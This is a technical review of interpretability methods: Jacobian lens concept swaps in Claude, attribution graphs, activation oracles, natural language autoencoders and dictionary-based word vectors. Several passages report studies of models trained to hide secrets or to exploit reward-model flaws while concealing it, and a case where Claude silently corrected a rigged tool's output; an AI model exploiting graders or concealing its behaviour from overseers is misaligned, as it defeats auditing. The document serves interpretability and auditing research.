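The Jacobian lens allows a narrower change than copying a whole activation, because it assigns every token a direction at every layer. Suppose $v_s$ is the direction for "spider" and $v_t$ the direction for "ant". Gurnee and colleagues calculate how much of each direction the activation $h$ contains, which gives two coordinates, $c_s$ and $c_t$. They then exchange the coordinates and leave the rest of the activation alone:

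$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (c_t - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_t)\,v_t.$$

In a simplified example, the spider direction is (1, 0, 0) and the ant direction is (0, 1, 0). Swapping the activation's spider and ant coordinates turns (3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2). Real word directions overlap, so calculating the coordinates requires correcting for the overlap.

Barez and colleagues see this use in interventions as an advantage over the logit lens and the tuned lens, which they regard as mainly tools for reading a model's internal states. However, Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that used directions found with the logit lens to redirect a model's answers.

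Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Swapping its internal representation of "spider" for that of "ant" at every position changes its top answer to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-step prompts, each time replacing the true intermediate concept, such as "spider", with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

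The swap might work only because the directions for "spider" and "ant" contain some of the directions for "8" and "6", so that replacing "spider" with "ant" also replaces some "8" with "6". A control experiment swapped the answers directly and varied the layers at which each swap was made. The intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than the answer swap. In some layers, therefore, replacing "spider" with "ant" works better than replacing "8" with "6". The natural explanation is that the model has not yet calculated the number of legs at those layers, and that later layers calculate it from whichever animal is represented.

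These word directions are a small part of how the model represents the intermediate. For 90 two-step prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate, such as China, by averaging activations over other prompts that imply it and subtracting the average for all intermediates. They split this vector into a part made from 25 word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for about 10–15% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and this fell to 6% when they held the relevant word directions at their original values.

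Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude finishes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already shows "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swap it for "light", the line ends in "morning light" instead. The swap also changes the word before the rhyme, which suggests that Claude chooses earlier words to suit a planned ending.

For the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens shows the intermediate results in Opus 4.5 in the order the calculation requires. The value 21 reaches the top of the list about 71% of the way through the model, followed by 42, and then by 49 only in the last layers. Activation patching provides causal evidence that these values matter at the same depths.

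Gurnee and colleagues also replaced one concept in prompts about its different attributes, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Swapping France for China, for example, should change all three answers to match. Swaps changed the answer as expected in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures clustered where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The researchers leave open whether the model handles small numbers by another route or represents them in directions that the lens misses.

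They also deleted the ten strongest word directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Deleting them over the widest range cut accuracy on the two-step prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell far less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, as one would expect if these directions carry intermediate results that the model has not written down.

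### Neel Nanda's review of the evidence

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper. The collected commentaries open with Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) and include a review by Neel Nanda, who worked on *R-Lens*. Nanda also published the review online as *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*.

Nanda examines two ways in which the factual swaps could succeed without two-step reasoning. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might add "capital city" to a general direction for Frenchness and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. Or the directions for France and Paris might be so similar that swapping one roughly swaps the other. If either explanation were right, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate at the same layers,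 but in the timing experiment it did not. Nanda concludes that the first explanation is unlikely and the second is false. He adds that in his own replication on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The argument is therefore stronger for the Claude models, on average, than for any given prompt in another model.

Nanda finds another experiment even harder to explain away. The prompt gives Claude a history of choices between A and B, along with whether the latest outcome made it happy or sad, and Claude must answer with one letter. At the full stop that ends the prompt, the lens shows words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping these plans between the happy and sad versions of the prompt flips the choice in both directions. Nanda sees no good reason for a full stop to carry such a plan unless the model later uses it.

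Wang and Reid of Fin AI Research reran the swaps with their own code. Their baseline was also Qwen3.6-27B, and they added two small looped models. They ran 90 two-step trials on each model.

| Model | Correct without a swap | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57 (63%) | 47 (52%) |
| Ouro-2.6B | 43 (48%) | 26 (29%) |
| Huginn-0125 | 25 (28%) | 5 (6%) |

The result for Qwen is close to the 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Huginn's low figure is weak evidence about whether it stores intermediates, since it usually fails the task anyway. Wang and Reid also deleted the direction for the concept each question was about. Qwen still gave 26 of its 36 correct answers, and it gave all 36 when they deleted an unrelated word's direction instead, so the effect is specific to the concept.

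Nanda expects the lens to miss things for two reasons. It is limited to single tokens, so it has no entry for "twenty-two" if the model's tokenizer splits numbers into digits. And if only one part of the network writes a concept and only one other part reads it, the two need not use the direction the rest of the network shares. He also expects false positives, because averaging over ordinary text gives only a crude, noisy estimate of each direction, and because people will misinterpret some readouts.

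Noise should do more harm in interventions than in reading. Deleting an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also amplifies the error. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens as a first-order approximation. Such approximations are most accurate for small changes, so swaps, which are large changes, call for caution. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B, deleting the direction for a false statement made the reply worse in 3 of 25 cases. The study concludes that the lens is more useful for reading than for intervening, though 18 of the 25 prompts shared one type of framing.

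Nanda distinguishes methods that find the variables a model stores from methods that find the algorithm that computes them, and puts the Jacobian lens in the first group. In the arithmetic example, the lens shows 21 and then 42. Patching can show that the final answer depends on both, but even if the lens is accurate, neither method shows how the layers in between double 21.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

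Attribution graphs try to fill this gap by drawing the connections between variables. Their variables are features, which researchers usually find with a sparse autoencoder or a close relative of one. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i d_i + b'.$$

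ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once. Nobody chooses the features in advance. Researchers label each one afterwards by reading passages that activate it. A feature can therefore stand for something that has no one-word name.

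Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They made the graph as follows:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that stands in for the model's MLPs. It has 30 million features across all layers.
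2. They ran the prompt and kept the attention weights of the original model.
3. Wherever the substitute's activations differed from the original's, they added an error node to make up the difference.
4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. Features became the nodes of the graph, and contributions became the arrows.
5. They removed nodes and arrows with little effect on the output, then grouped features with related meanings by hand.

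In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. The two paths meet at a group that promotes saying "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

A graph of this kind describes the substitute network, and the original may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered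 "Sacramento". Replacement features for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

Some of these checks are stricter than others. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Effects in later layers can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as when it produces "Sacramento".

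The graphs leave out a great deal. Error nodes have no interpretation. Because the method takes the attention weights as given, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to that position. Pruning and grouping discard more. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for a planned rhyme in about half the poems, and could not tell whether the model had no plan in the others or the transcoder had missed it.

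A feature with a clear label may also matter less than it seems. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 small with a task whose mechanism earlier researchers had mapped. The prompts mention two people who went somewhere, say that one of them gave an object, and stop at "to". The correct next word is the other person's name. Activation patching recovered the known attention heads (the separate units in an attention layer), and patching a single head closed the whole gap between source and target runs, with a score of 1.02.

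A sparse autoencoder then produced features that responded strongly to particular names. Deleting such features lowered the matching name's score by 0.7, while the right name led by an average of 3.73. Even after Munigety deleted fifteen of them at once, the model still scored the right name higher on 98% of prompts. The more selective a feature was, the weaker its causal effect tended to be (a correlation of −0.56). These figures come from one small model and one task, but they show that even a very strong match between a feature and a concept is poor evidence that the output depends on the feature.

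### Tests on tasks with known steps

In the Dallas example, the model could plausibly reach its answer through Texas, but nobody knows in advance that it does. Artificial puzzles allow a stricter check because the researchers know every correct intermediate state. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small looped transformers on puzzles that give a starting entity and a chain of relations to follow through an invented knowledge graph. They rewarded only the final answer during training.

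One of the two designs keeps the current entity at the position where the model will later give its answer. The logit lens, applied at that position after each loop, showed the correct entity every time, even on inputs of length 15, although training inputs had a maximum length of 12. Swapping in the activation from another puzzle at that position confirmed that the model uses this entity, because the model then applied the original puzzle's next relation to the other puzzle's entity.

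The second design passes the entity along from position to position. In 64 puzzles with 14 steps each, Liang and colleagues replaced the activation at position 5 with one from a puzzle that had the same relations but a different starting point. The entity at the next position changed to match the replacement in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer did so in 73.4%. A similar replacement at position 12, beyond the training length, changed the next entity accordingly in 56% of cases.

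Here the readout, the interventions and the known steps agree. But Liang and colleagues also found that both designs could reach correct answers by exploiting regularities in the task, without consistently representing the intended intermediate states. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model went through the expected steps. Models that learn the same problems may also solve them differently. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares networks that work through chains of up to eight or more links in vectors instead of words. Transplanting an intermediate vector redirected the answer in an orderly, step-by-step pattern in one variant, and much less clearly in another.

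Datta and colleagues tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,000 letter-counting questions whose correct answers were equally often 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1 regardless of the word, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly.

The models' activations nevertheless contained the count. Linear probes, trained on some words and tested on others, recovered it from the activation at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information does not reach that position. Near the output, the model's habitual answer overrides the rest. According to the logit lens, the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B raises the probability of the habitual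 answer by about 30 percentage points on average, and the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B does so by about 7. Datta and colleagues attribute most of this increase to the final MLP in Llama, and to the last two layers' MLPs and the final attention layer in Qwen. They conclude that these components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The logit-lens measurement subtracts the probability of the correct count from that of the model's final answer, using only questions the model got wrong. The difference must therefore be positive by the last layer, whatever happens in earlier layers. Its late growth is informative, but the wrong answer could be gaining probability without anything suppressing the correct one. A successful probe also does not show that the model's later layers can read the count in that form.

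Activation patching provides some independent support. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of one final-layer attention head from the source run made the correct answer less likely, with a restoration score of around −10% to −15%. No single attention layer consistently carried the count to the end of the prompt, though many layers had small positive effects, mostly below 5%. Datta and colleagues found the same late shift towards habitual answers in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned versions.

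## Free-text descriptions of internal states, checked against known answers

The word readouts described earlier leave readers to work out how "spider" and "legs" fit together. Other methods use a language model to describe the activation in sentences. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, do this without any training. Researchers insert the activation into a prompt, either in place of a word's embedding or at a middle layer, and let an ordinary model continue the text. LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers the researchers already know, and works much better.

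### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA to a wider range of questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained further to answer questions about activations. It does not see the text they came from. Training uses about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about instructions. The model under study has instructions to talk like a pirate, say, and the oracle has to describe the assistant's tone from activations in the conversation.
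- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, adapted from seven existing datasets.
- Prediction of up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from. Any text can supply these examples, so nobody has to label them.

The oracle's prompt contains the question and one placeholder, a question mark, for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation $v$ to the vector $h$ at the placeholder, rescaled to the length of $h$:

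$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 250, the program divides $v$ by 25 before adding it to $h$. Training then raises the probability of the known answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

The most demanding tests concern facts that appear nowhere in the text. In one, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that without activations, the oracle's input is the same for all 20 words, so no method can be right more than 5% of the time. Although 21% is low, the oracle must have got some information from the activations.

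Other results were mixed. The oracle scored 59% on models that follow a hidden instruction in their prompt, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no activations, in which the model writes the rest of a user message that begins "The secret is".

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave each model a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for that person's favourite food or country of origin, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The highest achievable accuracy is unclear, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

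An oracle usually answers even when it has little information. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the answers are often too vague to be wrong, and the oracle confidently makes up details when pressed to be specific. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to the LatentQA questions. Many of them are about prompt details that the activations may not contain, which encourages guessing.

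Another model generates their replacement questions by splitting a piece of written reasoning in two and writing questions about the second part. The oracle has to answer them from activations in the first part. These questions, together with changes to the layers, the training text and the insertion strength, raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

They also found that a careless test can make an oracle look worse than it is. On a yes-or-no test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But its score for "Yes" relative to "No" still separated the cases where "Yes" was correct from those where "No" was correct fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

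### Natural language autoencoders

Oracle training depends largely on questions with known answers, and for most activations nobody knows the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a training signal that does not need them. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to rebuild activations from an intermediate code, but its code is English text. It works as follows:

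1. The program takes an activation $h$ from a middle-to-late layer and rescales it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The program multiplies $h$ by a large constant and puts it in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer $h$ came from, reads $z$. A learned matrix and an added vector turn its activation at the last token into an estimate $\hat h$.
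4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring $\hat h$ closer to $h$, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

The loss is the average squared distance,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2.$$

Later papers also express it through cosine similarity. If both vectors have length 1,

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat h \rVert^2 - 2\,h^\top \hat h = 2\,(1 - \cos(h, \hat h)).$$

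The squared error is thus twice one minus the cosine, so a cosine of 0.8 gives a squared error of 0.4. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward in both forms, which always rank descriptions in the same order.

This loss doesn't require readable text, and untrained copies produce nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 writes each summary by reading a snippet of text and listing the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. About 95% of the training text resembles ordinary pretraining data, and the rest comes from transcripts used to train earlier Claude models.

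After the summaries alone, reconstructions typically account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. The finished NLAs reach 60–80%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then asked graders to answer questions about the text using only the descriptions. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% during training. They point out that a language model with the full text would do well on all these tests, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing NLAs with one another.

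A harder test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained documents about the flaws, they did well by search alone, and adding the NLA did not help.

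Blasi Núñez and colleagues built vectors that no single text had produced. For analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", they took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Across four open models, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the right word (here, "queen"), and almost none contained the subtracted one. Common association with the third word (here, "king") does not seem to explain all of these results, because in analogies where the description of that word alone never included the answer, the description of the combined vector still did 77–82% of the time.

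### False statements in fluent text

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give an example of an incorrect description in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. According to the text, Jonn Hart is a stage name and the artist's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly included the idea of a real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

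Such errors are common, and training does not remove them. In the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, also found that claims became less plausible during normal training. The studies used different models and measures, so their results need not conflict.

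Lek and colleagues judged 76–93% of claims from the four NLAs that accompanied the original paper to be unsupported or contradicted by the preceding text. Unsupported claims, which the text neither confirms nor denies, may still be true. The same descriptions also contained enough correct information for a grader who saw nothing else to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

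False details persist because the reward is calculated by comparing vectors, without checking whether each sentence is true. A wrong name may still help the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. The reward therefore favours true claims somewhat, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

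The reward can also fail to credit a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that amounts to "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but left and right still average to zero. Lek and colleagues show that if $\mu$ is the average of the activations compatible with a description, the lowest achievable expected loss is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert.$$

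This equals 2 with or without the word "horizontal".

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove it using the description. If the noisy vector could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it came from "right", so including that word is now rewarded. The table shows the share of claims that the text did not support.

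| Model | Original NLA | Repeat of original training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful to graders as those from the repeated training, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims directly, using another model to grade them against the text. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, a text about a university's Korean language programme was described as "Academic event or presentation announcement". When they added the grader only for 50 final rounds, after 500 ordinary ones, the claims became substantially more accurate and the descriptions lost much less detail.

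### Whether descriptions add anything to the prompt

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compares methods that read activations with a model that reads only the original text. On some existing tests, the descriptions added nothing to what that model could get from the text. An oracle can pass such a test through text inversion, which means recovering the nearby words from the activation and answering from them. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* cites a similar result for reconstruction, in which the activation could be rebuilt about as well from a description by a language model given only the text as from the verbalizer's description.

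These results show that the tests cannot detect privileged information (information about the model that its input does not reveal), but they do not settle whether the methods ever find any. The secret words and invented people are better tests because the prompts do not contain the answers. Earlier LatentQA models did not do significantly better than chance on a test with invented people, whereas the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did better than untrained models. Those oracles were trained on the original models, before the models were taught the secrets, so the answers could not have come from the oracles' own memory.

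That is not true of the auditing game, where the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on the documents about flawed reward models. The verbalizer could have detected chocolate in a recipe and supplied the rest from its training. Such a description would still help an auditor, but it would not show that the activation contained the motive.

In response to the worry about text inversion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbalizer cannot reproduce the whole input, because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and many training passages are longer. They do find that it quotes some sentences word for word. The length limit also doesn't prevent the verbalizer from summarizing the input, which is what it first learned to do.

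Bazzani and Mossing asked whether descriptions can reveal something that a model has picked up from a text but cannot report. They had Qwen3-8B identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. The clues were therefore in the text, and the descriptions contained information that Qwen had extracted but could not state when asked.

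They had less success identifying what caused an answer. In one test, Qwen got a multiple-choice question wrong after a misleading hint, and a grader had to judge from the description whether the hint caused the error. The researchers could check this judgement because they had also run the question without the hint. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and better NLA designs did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite a separate study in which NLAs and several related methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

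### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a description based entirely on an activation can misrepresent what the activation does in the computation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. They contrast this with the Dallas experiment, where swapping Texas features for California ones could have proved the explanation wrong. An NLA's reconstruction score provides no such test because it doesn't measure the activation's effect on the computation.

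*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes whether a claim is true from whether it is grounded in the activation. For example, if a verbalizer recognised a text about a Korean dynasty and added a correct date from its own knowledge, the claim would be true but not grounded.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of this, describing the verbalizer as a black box that might infer more than the activation contains. Their defence is to test individual descriptions by editing them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted the related words. They ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common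 new rhymes were "mouse" and "house".

In another test, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and again added the resulting difference. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The result is better evidence than the rhyme test, where the edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. However, Claude's even answers depended on small details of the prompt, and the behaviour did not seem to recur on Claude's public interface.

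Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state affects the answer. But they argue that Claude may have responded to the added vector as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers, so the result does not show that Claude had a belief about its reward. Adding a direction for "mouse" could also steer Claude towards mice whether or not the original description was accurate. The edits show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that Claude uses, but not that the verbalizer described the activation correctly.

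Checks that do not involve the NLA avoid this problem. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand. A separately built attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the problem. In another case, an early version of Claude answered some English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the users to be native Russian speakers. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

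### A ranked list or a paragraph

A verbalizer's paragraph is easier to read than a lens's ranked list. "Rabbit" near the top of a list could be a topic, a memory or a planned rhyme, and a sentence can specify which. But a verbalizer's errors are harder to notice, because it still writes fluent English when it fails, whereas a failing lens often shows fragments or unrelated words.

A lens's list of words is easier to check than an NLA's description. A lens applies a fixed calculation, so the same activation always gives the same words, and researchers can swap a word's direction to test its effect. The activation swap that Gong and colleagues used allows a similar check on longer phrases. An NLA has one reconstruction score for the whole description. Readers can check the description's claims about the input against the input text, but they have no record of the model's reasoning to check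 its claims about that reasoning, which are usually the reason for using an NLA.

With both methods that produce free text, repeated claims are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens for this reason, and they trust themes more than details. Bauer and colleagues used a secret-word test on which oracles were right 46.6% of the time. They took ten answers to each question and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed on it. The kept answers were right 94.3% of the time but covered only 19.4% of the questions.

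## Attaching dictionary senses and definitions to vectors

A lens may show "bank", and a verbalizer may produce a sentence about a bank, but neither provides a dictionary entry that a program can look up. Researchers were linking vectors to dictionaries several years before the logit lens, mostly to make the vectors more useful. They have adjusted word vectors to fit a lexicon, built a separate vector for each sense, re-expressed vectors as positions on scales between opposites, and used models to generate definitions.

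### Moving word vectors towards their dictionary neighbours

Retrofitting takes finished word vectors and moves words that a lexicon links closer together. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, start from static embeddings such as word2vec, which give each word $i$ one vector $\hat q_i$. They look for new vectors $q_i$ that minimise

$$\Psi(Q) = \sum_i \alpha_i \lVert q_i - \hat q_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \beta_{ij} \lVert q_i - q_j \rVert^2,$$

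where $E$ is the set of links in the lexicon, each counted once. The first sum penalises moving a word away from its original position, and the second penalises distance between linked words. Setting the slope to zero for one word at a time gives the update rule

$$q_i = \frac{\sum_j \beta_{ij}\, q_j + \alpha_i\, \hat q_i}{\sum_j \beta_{ij} + \alpha_i}.$$

The new vector is a weighted average of the word's original vector and its neighbours' current vectors. Faruqui and colleagues set $\alpha_i$ to 1 and $\beta_{ij}$ to 1 divided by the number of neighbours, so the neighbours together count as much as the original.

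Suppose two synonyms have starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all the weights are 1. The first update moves the first word halfway to its neighbour, to (0.5, 0.5). The second word then moves to the average of (0.5, 0.5) and its own starting point, which is (0.25, 0.75). The next round gives (0.625, 0.375) and about (0.31, 0.69), and the vectors converge to (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The distance between them falls from 1.41 to 0.47 but not to zero, because every update includes the word's starting point in the average.

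In practice, ten rounds are enough, and processing a graph of 100,000 words takes about five seconds. The table shows results for word2vec vectors trained on 100 billion words of news. The top row gives the original scores, and the other rows give the change after retrofitting to each lexicon.

| Lexicon | Agreement with human similarity ratings | Choosing a synonym | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
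| none | 67.8 | 85.3 | 73.9 |
| PPDB, a database of paraphrases | +5.4 | +10.7 | −2.3 |
| WordNet, synonyms only | +0.7 | +9.3 | −13.6 |
| WordNet, with more general and more specific terms | +2.5 | +9.3 | −10.7 |
| FrameNet, which groups words by type of situation | −3.2 | +1.3 | −7.3 |

The synonym test has only 80 questions, so ten points correspond to eight questions. In the analogy test, the task is to complete a pair of words so that they are related in the same way as a given pair, such as "walking" and "walked". According to Faruqui and colleagues, scores fall on this test because it is about grammar, while the lexicons add information about meaning. FrameNet does worst on the other two tests, probably because its groups are so abstract that "push" and "growth" can belong to the same one.

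Retrofitting can't separate the senses of a word. Its graph has one node per word, so WordNet's links pull the single vector for "bank" towards "slope", "ridge" and "array" at once.

### One vector for each sense

Rothe and Schütze (2015), in *AutoExtend*, divide each word vector among the word's senses. They call a word in one particular sense a lexeme, so "suit" has one lexeme in the synset for lawsuits and another in the synset for clothes. Their two assumptions are that a word is the sum of its lexemes and that a synset is the sum of the lexemes in it:

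$$w_i = \sum_j l_{ij}, \qquad s_j = \sum_i l_{ij}.$$

Here $l_{ij}$ is the lexeme of word $i$ in synset $j$. If "suit" has the vector (4, 2), for example, the method might assign (3, 1) to the legal sense and (1, 1) to the clothing sense. The legal synset's vector is the sum of (3, 1) and the vectors assigned to the legal senses of "lawsuit" and "case".

Many such divisions would satisfy the equations. AutoExtend chooses one by training an autoencoder that turns the word vectors into synset vectors and back. Each coordinate has its own set of weights, which keeps the calculation manageable. A further constraint encourages synsets to have similar vectors if WordNet links them. This constraint matters most for synsets with a single word, which share no lexemes with other words.

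The resulting vectors are in the same space as the original word vectors, so a program can search for a word's nearest neighbours among both words and senses. The neighbours of "suit" include its businessman, playing-card and petition senses. Adding the vectors to an existing system for word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing the right dictionary sense for a word in a sentence, raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 66.5% on one standard test and from 72.3% to 73.6% on another.

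A simpler approach combines the vectors of a synset's member words without dividing them first. When Rothe and Schütze tried this with sums, accuracy on the two tests fell to 62.6% and 69.4%. Patel, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Semi-automatic WordNet Linking using Word Embeddings*, used averages to match synsets between the English and Hindi wordnets. They learned a matrix that maps one language's vectors onto the other's, then ranked the candidates for each synset. The correct match ranked first in 29% of cases and in the top ten in 60%. For verbs, it ranked in the top ten in only 37% of cases.

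Patel and colleagues hoped that averaging the vectors of a synset's words would cancel out the unwanted meanings of ambiguous words. This can't happen in a synset with only one word. Six of WordNet's ten noun senses of "bank", including the riverbank and the flight maneuver, have "bank" as their only word, so all six would get the same vector.

### Sense vectors from words in context

Transformers made it possible to build sense vectors from examples. *Language Modelling Makes Sense* (2019) starts from text in which people have marked the WordNet sense of each word. To get a vector for a sense $s$, the method runs a language model (usually BERT, an early transformer) on every sentence that contains the sense, and averages the $n$ contextual vectors $c_k$ at the marked word:

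$$v_s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k.$$

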